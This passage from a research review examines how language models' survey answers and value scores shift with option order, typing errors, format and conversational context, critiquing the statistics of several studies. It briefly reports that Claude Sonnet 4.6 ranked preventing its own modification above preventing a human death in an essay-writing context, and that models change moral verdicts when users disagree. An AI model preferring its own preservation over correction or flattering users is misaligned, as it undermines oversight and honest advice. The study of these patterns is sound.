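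Tjuatja and colleagues also added three kinds of typing error as controls. They replaced an occasional letter, swapped two letters within a word, or scrambled all the letters of a word except the first and last. They expected these changes to have no effect, since people can usually still read the text. But 57 of the 108 tests in their results show a significant shift. In the acquiescence questions, scrambling words changed how often GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the first answer by 28.7 points, while the wording "wouldn't you agree" changed it by only 5.5.

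Chat training made the Llama 2 models less sensitive to most of the changes that affect people and more sensitive to typing errors. When an error had a significant effect on both versions of a model, the effect was on average 68% larger in the chat version. People shift more when they are uncertain about the original question, but none of the nine models consistently showed this pattern. Models whose answers resembled American opinion were no more likely to react like people when the question changed.

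### WVS questions and the last option

Rupprecht and colleagues tested nine newer models, most of them released in 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, three smaller Llama models, Mistral-7B, Phi-3.5-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-1.5-6B. Each model answered 62 WVS questions 25 times in each of 12 versions. The researchers changed the middle option, removed "don't know", added an emotional appeal, reversed the order of the options, and altered the questions with typing errors, synonyms or a paraphrase. One version combined a paraphrase with reversed options.

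All nine models chose an option more often when it moved from the start of the list to the end. The increase ranged from 5% to 2,027%. With the largest increase, for Llama 3.1 8B, the option became about 21 times as common. That could be a rise from 0.5% to 11% of answers or from 4% to 85%, so the figure doesn't show how far the model's average answers moved.

Position also may not have caused the whole effect. Rupprecht and colleagues describe reversal as swapping the labels while the numbers stay in place, so a preference for high numbers would look like a preference for the last option. In their printed example of the combined version, however, the numbers move with the labels.

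The "don't know" answers provide some evidence that position itself matters. This option normally comes last, but it comes first, still numbered −1, in the version that combines the paraphrase with reversed options. Compared with the paraphrase alone, the share of "don't know" and unusable answers in the combined version fell from 38% to 10% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 36% to 7% for Yi-1.5-6B, and from 28% to zero for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models may therefore have chosen "don't know" partly because it was the last option. The share did not fall in every model, and it rose in the smallest Llama.

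Adding a middle option made the models' answers more moderate, at least on short scales. All nine models' average answers were closer to the centre on five-point versions than on four-point versions, by 0.16 to 0.53 scale points. On eleven-point versions, six models' averages were closer to the centre than on ten-point versions, and three were further away. Removing the "don't know" option had no consistent effect.

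Typing errors changed the answers here too. Depending on the model and the kind of error, 24% to 100% of the questions no longer had exactly the same distribution of answers. The upper end is misleading for models whose answers vary between runs. If a model chooses one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, two sets of 25 runs with the same prompt will match exactly only about 12% of the time. The 24% comes from Llama 3.3 70B, whose answers varied very little between runs, so typing errors probably did affect some of its answers.

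### Why do the two studies disagree?

The title of Rupprecht and colleagues' paper refers to "human-like biases", while Tjuatja and colleagues conclude that models generally fail to behave like people. The studies differ partly because they tested different models. Tjuatja and colleagues included three models without chat training, which often showed the largest effects, while all of Rupprecht and colleagues' models had chat training. The studies also have only three tests in common: option order, the middle option and "don't know". Rupprecht and colleagues did not test acquiescence. They also did not test "forbid" against "allow", on which Tjuatja and colleagues' models rarely matched people.

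The criteria for what counts as human-like differ even more. Tjuatja and colleagues compare a prompt to a written survey, in which people tend to favour the first option, so they count a preference for the last option as the opposite of human behaviour. Rupprecht and colleagues also expected a preference for the first option, but when they found the reverse, they compared the prompts to a spoken survey, in which people sometimes favour the last. The same result can therefore count as human-like in one study and not in the other. All nine models in the newer study would fail the order test by the older study's standard.

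A prompt resembles a written survey because it is text, and a spoken one because a model processes it in order, as a listener does. Unless researchers choose which kind to compare it with before they see the results, they can call almost any order effect human-like.

The older study also requires models to ignore typing errors, which Rupprecht and colleagues treat as a separate question about robustness. By that standard, the models they tested would not look very human either. They acknowledge in their conclusion that the models' biases only sometimes match people's, so the two studies' findings differ less than their headlines suggest.

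### Direction, size and harmless changes

Models' shifts best match the direction of people's when the change involves a middle option. Most models in both studies gave more moderate answers in the same version of the question as people do, though the studies measured this differently. When the order of the options changes, models differ from one another, and people's pattern depends on whether they read or hear the question. On yes-or-no questions, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some current models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no".

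These differences between models weaken a common defence of survey data. Experienced analysts put little trust in the exact percentage who agree with a statement. They compare groups of respondents instead, assuming that the form of the question shifts every group equally and the effect cancels out. Kalton and Schuman report that this is often, but not always, true of people. The assumption is riskier for language models, because the same prompt can push one model towards "agree" and another towards "disagree", so giving every model the same prompt does not make their scores comparable.

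The size of the effects is harder to compare, because most studies of models measure something different from studies of people. Order effects appear to be much larger in small models than in people. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* describes the effects in people as generally modest, but reports that reversing the scale moved Phi-3-mini's average answer by a fifth of the scale. In Meyer and colleagues' personality data, response bias also explains far more of the differences between models than of those between people.

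To find out whether people really ignore harmless changes, researchers have to test people and models on the same changes. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) compared people with five open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Both groups rated how offensive comments were, or named the emotion in a text, under ten versions of the instructions. These are labelling tasks rather than value questions, but they also have no single correct answer.

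Some of the changes also shifted people's answers. Reversing the order of the labels significantly changed their ratings of offensiveness, but misspelling the labels had no significant effect on that task. On the emotion task, misspelling the labels changed people's choices, while shuffling them had no significant effect. An instruction to be careful also changed people's answers on the emotion task but barely affected the models. Replacing the labels had a large effect on both people and models.

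Li and colleagues conclude that people are less sensitive than models to typing errors and reversed labels. On average, their measure of change was higher for people (0.32) than for models (0.22), but this is probably because they had only ten human ratings per text and version, and 100 from each model. Small samples differ by chance even when nothing has changed. The type of change mattered much less for people, whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.03 across the versions, compared with 0.14 for the models. The p-values for people are probably too low, because the tests treat all the texts as independent although each person rated about twenty of them.

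### Many people or one model many times

The same small influence can look very different in a survey and in repeated runs of a model, because a survey averages over many people with different opinions, while the runs all question the same model. Suppose each respondent, human or model, has a leaning between 0 and 100 on some question and says yes if it is above 50, and that moving "yes" to the top of the list adds 2 to every leaning. Among 1,000 people spread evenly over the range, only the 20 or so between 48 and 50 change their answer, so support rises by two percentage points. A model that always gives its most likely answer would switch from no to yes in every run if its leaning were 49, a shift of 100 percentage points, but would not switch at all if its leaning were 40.

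Asking more questions solves this, but repeating the same question does not. If the model's leanings were spread evenly over many questions, it would change its answer on about 2% of them, or roughly one of the 62 in Rupprecht and colleagues' study. But reversing the options changed the answer distribution on 56% of the four-point questions for Gemini 1.5 Pro and on 20% for Mistral-7B. Both models almost always repeated their answers when the prompt stayed the same, so chance explains little of the change.

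The consistency ratio and the mismatch rate have no direct human counterpart. They count every changed answer, including changes that cancel out. In a split-ballot experiment, each person sees only one version of the question, so the result shows only the net change. A difference of two points could mean that 2% of people would switch to "yes" and nobody would switch to "no", or that 12% would switch to "yes" and 10% to "no". A model's mismatch rate of 20% is therefore a different quantity from a two-point effect in people. A fair comparison would use the model's net shift, averaged over many questions.

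Repeated runs can also make a result look more certain than it is. On the original ten-point WVS questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Phi-3.5-mini, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-6B gave the same answer in all 25 runs. Those runs contain no more information than one run, unlike answers from 25 separate people. For a claim about one model, the number of questions is a better guide to the sample size, and Tjuatja and colleagues use it this way in their tests. For a claim about language models in general, the sample is Rupprecht and colleagues' nine models. If each were equally likely to favour the first or the last option, the probability of all nine leaning the same way by chance would be 1 in 256. But four of the nine are Llama models, which probably share much of their training, so the evidence is weaker than that number suggests.

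## Do shifting answers mean that a model has no stable values?

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the ease with which a model's answers change. Some conclude that value scores mostly reflect how the values are measured. Others find that models answer most value questions fairly consistently. Still others think a model has values, but that these depend on context, such as whether it is writing a news article or a Reddit post.

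### The case that the method makes the score

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They examined whether the models' answers stay the same when the format changes in ways that should not matter, whether answers on some topics predict answers on others, and whether a prompt can make a model answer like people from a given country.

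To test format, they took 180 questions from the WVS and Pew surveys, reversed the four answer options, and asked for either a number or the text of an option. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data, which is 0.114. Neighbouring answers on a four-point scale are 0.33 apart, so a model exceeds 0.114 if it moves by one option in the same direction on just over a third of the questions.

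In another test, the models judged cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating had an effect of 0.770 on the preference between long-term and short-term orientation, but only 0.015 on attitudes to hierarchy. Changing the number of scale points had an effect of at most 0.088. These figures are a rough guide, because the printed formula multiplies each group's average by its share of the data. This halves the difference between two groups of equal size, and produces a difference between groups of unequal size even if their averages are the same.

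The evidence on extrapolation doesn't count against models in particular, because human survey data has the same problem. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries using some of the six dimensions of a culture survey, then compared the result with a grouping based on all six. With few dimensions, the match was close to chance both for real survey data and for models playing people from those countries.

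The models also failed to imitate particular countries. Their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. An optimised prompt that included examples reduced this ratio to 1.94. If the human answers are country averages, as they appear to be, this comparison is too strict, because a real Jordanian's answers would probably also be further from Jordan's average than Lebanon's average is. Khan and colleagues warn against concluding that such evaluations are fundamentally invalid.

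### Evidence for consistency

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* They had GPT-4 write and translate more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics, then compared models' answers across paraphrases, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and four languages. GPT-4o and the open models with at least 34 billion parameters were fairly consistent in all four comparisons.

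On their measure, 0 means identical answers and 0.46 means a complete reversal between "support" and "oppose". Across related questions on American topics, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 averaged 0.19 and people averaged 0.29. Llama 3 scored about 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia. Euthanasia and religious freedom were among the least stable topics for both chat models and people.

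The comparison with people favours the models because Moore and colleagues used each model's probabilities for the options, but only the chosen answers for people. By their formula, a person who answers "yes" to one question and "no" to a related one gets an inconsistency score of 0.46. A model whose probability of "yes" falls from 60% to 40% scores only about 0.07, even though its most likely answer has also changed. So the result doesn't show that models change their answers less often than people do.

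A low score can also mean that a model ignores the question. Models without chat training looked even more consistent, and that version of Llama 3 averaged 0.12. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that such models spread their answers almost evenly whatever the question, and a perfectly even spread would score 0. Moore and colleagues therefore treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for having a value.

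The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Moore and colleagues mostly changed the question, while Khan and colleagues mostly changed how the model had to answer it. Changing the presentation generally shifts answers more than paraphrasing does, so the same model could look consistent in the first study and inconsistent in the second. Even in Moore and colleagues' study, most models were somewhat less consistent when they wrote open-ended answers.

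### Values that depend on the context

Even a model whose answers don't depend on formatting may answer differently after a different conversation. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) had each of 21 models chat with a copy of itself about grammar, jokes, poems, history or chess, then answer the 40-item PVQ. For Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, the order of the ten values after one topic correlated at 0.84 with the order after another. The correlation was 0.73 for Qwen-72B and 0.47 for the largest Llama 2 chat model. The paper's description suggests that each repetition kept the same order of answer options for all five topics. If so, a tendency to choose options in certain positions could account for some of this stability.

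Assigned roles were less stable. Kovač and colleagues had the models play 60 Tolkien characters and checked whether the characters ranked the same way on each value when the conversation topic changed, for example whether Gandalf still valued benevolence more than the same characters. The highest correlation between topics was 0.43. For Mixtral, the correlation fell from 0.42 after three messages to about 0.16 after 43, although each character's own order of values stayed about as stable. The characters had drifted towards a shared profile, which suggests that the model has a default it returns to.

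*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied the task instead of the role. Five models chose between two countries or two outcomes while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script, or with no stated task. For Llama 3.3 70B, 37% of comparisons between tasks showed a significant difference in country preferences. Paraphrasing produced a significant difference in 10% of comparisons, and temperature did so in 5%, the rate expected by chance at the usual significance threshold.

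This does not show that context matters more than option order, because Trhlik and colleagues removed the order effect before making the comparison. They kept only the decisions that stayed the same when the two countries swapped places, about 80% of the total.

The models' broad priorities stayed much the same when the task changed. Across 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, sums of money and nuclear war, the rankings from two tasks correlated at 0.96 on average. The exact order was less stable, with 60.8% of outcomes changing rank significantly between at least two of the five tasks. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing its own modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did not do this for any region when it was writing a news article or a Reddit post, or when no task was stated.

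For the median pair of outcomes, the amount of one that a model would trade for the other varied by a factor of 2.47. This figure exaggerates instability when an outcome's estimated value is close to zero. A move from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the ratio, even though the model's preference has hardly changed.

### What does a changed answer measure?

Suppose that a new prompt reduces the odds of "yes" by a tenth on every question, and the researcher records only the likelier answer.

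| Probability of "yes" before | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.04 | 0.94 | 48% | Changes to "no" |
| 70% | 2.33 | 2.10 | 68% | Stays "yes" |
| 90% | 9.00 | 8.10 | 89% | Stays "yes" |

The prompt has the same effect on the odds each time, but only the nearly undecided answer flips. The prompt would have to reduce the odds by almost 90% to flip the answer in the last row.

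Flip rates therefore depend on how many close decisions a questionnaire contains. This prompt flips every "yes" whose original probability is between 50% and about 52.6%. If 20 of one model's 100 answers fall in that range and only 2 of another's do, their flip rates are 20% and 2%, even though both are equally sensitive to the prompt. A model can also be consistently undecided, with a probability close to 50% in every format, but its changing answers make its attitude look unstable.

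Several results support this explanation. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) compares multiple-choice questions whose answers change when the options move with questions whose answers stay the same. In the median test, the question whose answer changed had the smaller gap between its two leading options in 85% of comparisons. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* measures how often models change their verdict on moral questions when a user states the opposite opinion. Across ten recent models, the effect was about 40 percentage points larger where a model's own 21 repeated answers were divided than where they all agreed. However, a user's disagreement is a stronger influence than a change of format and may act differently.

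Near-indifference could also explain a result that Khan and colleagues attribute to the method. Following earlier work by Mazeika and colleagues, they asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in different countries. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, it favoured some countries over others. When they added a "no preference" option, it chose that in every comparison. A model with only slight preferences would behave this way, but so would one that had learned to give the approved answer whenever it was available.

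### Changes that indifference cannot explain

Some firmly held answers also change. In the test with a disagreeing user, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 17.5 percentage points more often even on questions where its 21 earlier answers had all agreed. Such questions accounted for about half the total effect in the three models that changed most. Some of these answers may have been less firm than they looked, since a model that gives the other answer 13% of the time would still give 21 identical answers in about one case in twenty. But this is unlikely to explain so large a share of the changes.

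*Consider, Then Choose* tests answers the model is more certain of, in decisions between 20 options. It measures certainty by assessing each option separately. Reordering the options changed more than a third of the answers with a certainty below 80%, about 17% of those between 90% and 99.9%, and 7% of those at 99.9% or more. A small shift in the odds could not change the answers in the last group, because a certainty of 99.9% means odds of about 1,000 to 1.

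Models can also be confident in an answer after switching to it. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) examines cases where models abandon a correct answer under social pressure or a bare cue. The models' initial confidence barely predicted which answers would change (0.62 on a measure where 0.5 is chance), and after switching, they gave the new, wrong answer an average probability of 0.92. These questions had correct answers, but similar failures occur on value questionnaires. For example, reversing the MFQ scale made Qwen3-8B likely to fail the questionnaire's easy attention checks.

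Indifference also doesn't explain why many answers move in the same direction. If a prompt changed close decisions at random, most of the changes would cancel out in a value score. But the response bias that Meyer and colleagues measured shifts answers across a whole questionnaire in one direction. Similarly, all five models in Trhlik and colleagues' study ranked countries of the Global South higher when writing a video script than on average across the tasks.

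### Testing the three views

The three views lead to different expectations, though their proponents do not state all of them.

| View | Averaging over many formats | More capable models | Contested questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores reflect the method | No profile emerges that holds across formats | Still unstable | About as unstable as others |
| Models are fairly consistent | A stable profile emerges quickly | More stable | Less stable than others |
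| Values depend on context | A stable profile emerges within each context | Steadier within a context, but not necessarily between contexts | More dependent on context |

Hung provides the most direct test of averaging, with five models' preferences about AI welfare. The reliability of a model's profile, meaning how well a new set of formats would reproduce what distinguishes it from other models, is

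reliability = V_model / (V_model + V_format / f + V_noise / (f × r))

Here *f* is the number of formats and *r* the number of repetitions in each. V_model is the variance between models that persists across formats (0.028), V_format is the part that changes with the format (0.196), and V_noise is the variation between repetitions (0.328). One answer in one format gives a reliability of 0.05. Five formats with five repetitions each give 0.35. Doubling the repetitions raises this to 0.38, while doubling the formats raises it to 0.52. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats with five repetitions each.

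These figures are a reason not to rely on an average over a few formats, but they don't show that models have no stable values. Five formats were enough to reach a reliability of 0.89 on whether a model would keep human oversight. However, Hung could not detect a lasting difference between the models on four other outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights.

Averaging within one questionnaire can produce a stable profile that is specific to that questionnaire. Zhang and colleagues queried each of 106 models 150,000 times, across 625 situations, and found that the answers varied around a stable centre. All six GPT models they list scored highest on stimulation, whereas studies using the PVQ usually find universalism or benevolence near the top. Chetvergov and colleagues ranked values using ratings and free replies for the same situations, and the two rankings agreed only loosely.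 Comparisons between models look somewhat more promising, since Didenko and colleagues found that the models' order partly survived changes that shifted their scores.

More capable models are not clearly more stable. Kovač and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about model size. Zhang and colleagues report mixed figures, although they argue that newer generations have more concentrated values. The spread is 0.099 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.080 for GPT-4.1 and 0.150 for GPT-5, and is largest for Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.480.

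Trhlik and colleagues call Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most context-sensitive of the models they tested and Llama 3.1 8B the least. In the test with 50 outcomes, 33% of Claude's rank changes were statistically significant, compared with 12% of Llama's. Yet the average change was almost the same, 2.6 places for Claude and 2.7 for Llama. Claude's answers may have been less noisy, which makes a shift of the same size easier to detect. Claude's trade-offs between outcomes did vary more than Llama's, by a median factor of 3.68 compared with 1.69.

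Chat training may alter these context effects without creating them. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-32B's value profile already changed with context before chat training, and that chat training then altered the size and direction of some shifts.

The view that only the method matters fits the evidence on contested questions least well. Moore and colleagues found that Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent across related questions on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones, though GPT-4o was only 17% more consistent. A tendency to say "yes" could widen this gap. Among the American questions in English, "yes" meant support for the topic in 94% of the uncontroversial questions but only 65% of the controversial ones, so a model that always said "yes" would look more consistent on the uncontroversial ones.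 Paraphrases avoid this problem because "yes" means the same thing in each version, and consistency across paraphrases was also higher on uncontroversial topics.

Trhlik and colleagues found a smaller difference for country preferences. Context had a significant effect in 40% of comparisons on subjective traits, such as which country has better "vibes", and in 31% on democracy and life expectancy. The gap was wider in the test with 50 outcomes, where 34% of rank changes were significant for animal welfare and 7% for world events such as nuclear war.

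However, a model may answer firmly on a question that divides people, such as euthanasia, and waver on one that most people consider obvious. Researchers can check this by asking each question repeatedly in several formats and comparing flip rates only between questions on which the model was equally undecided.
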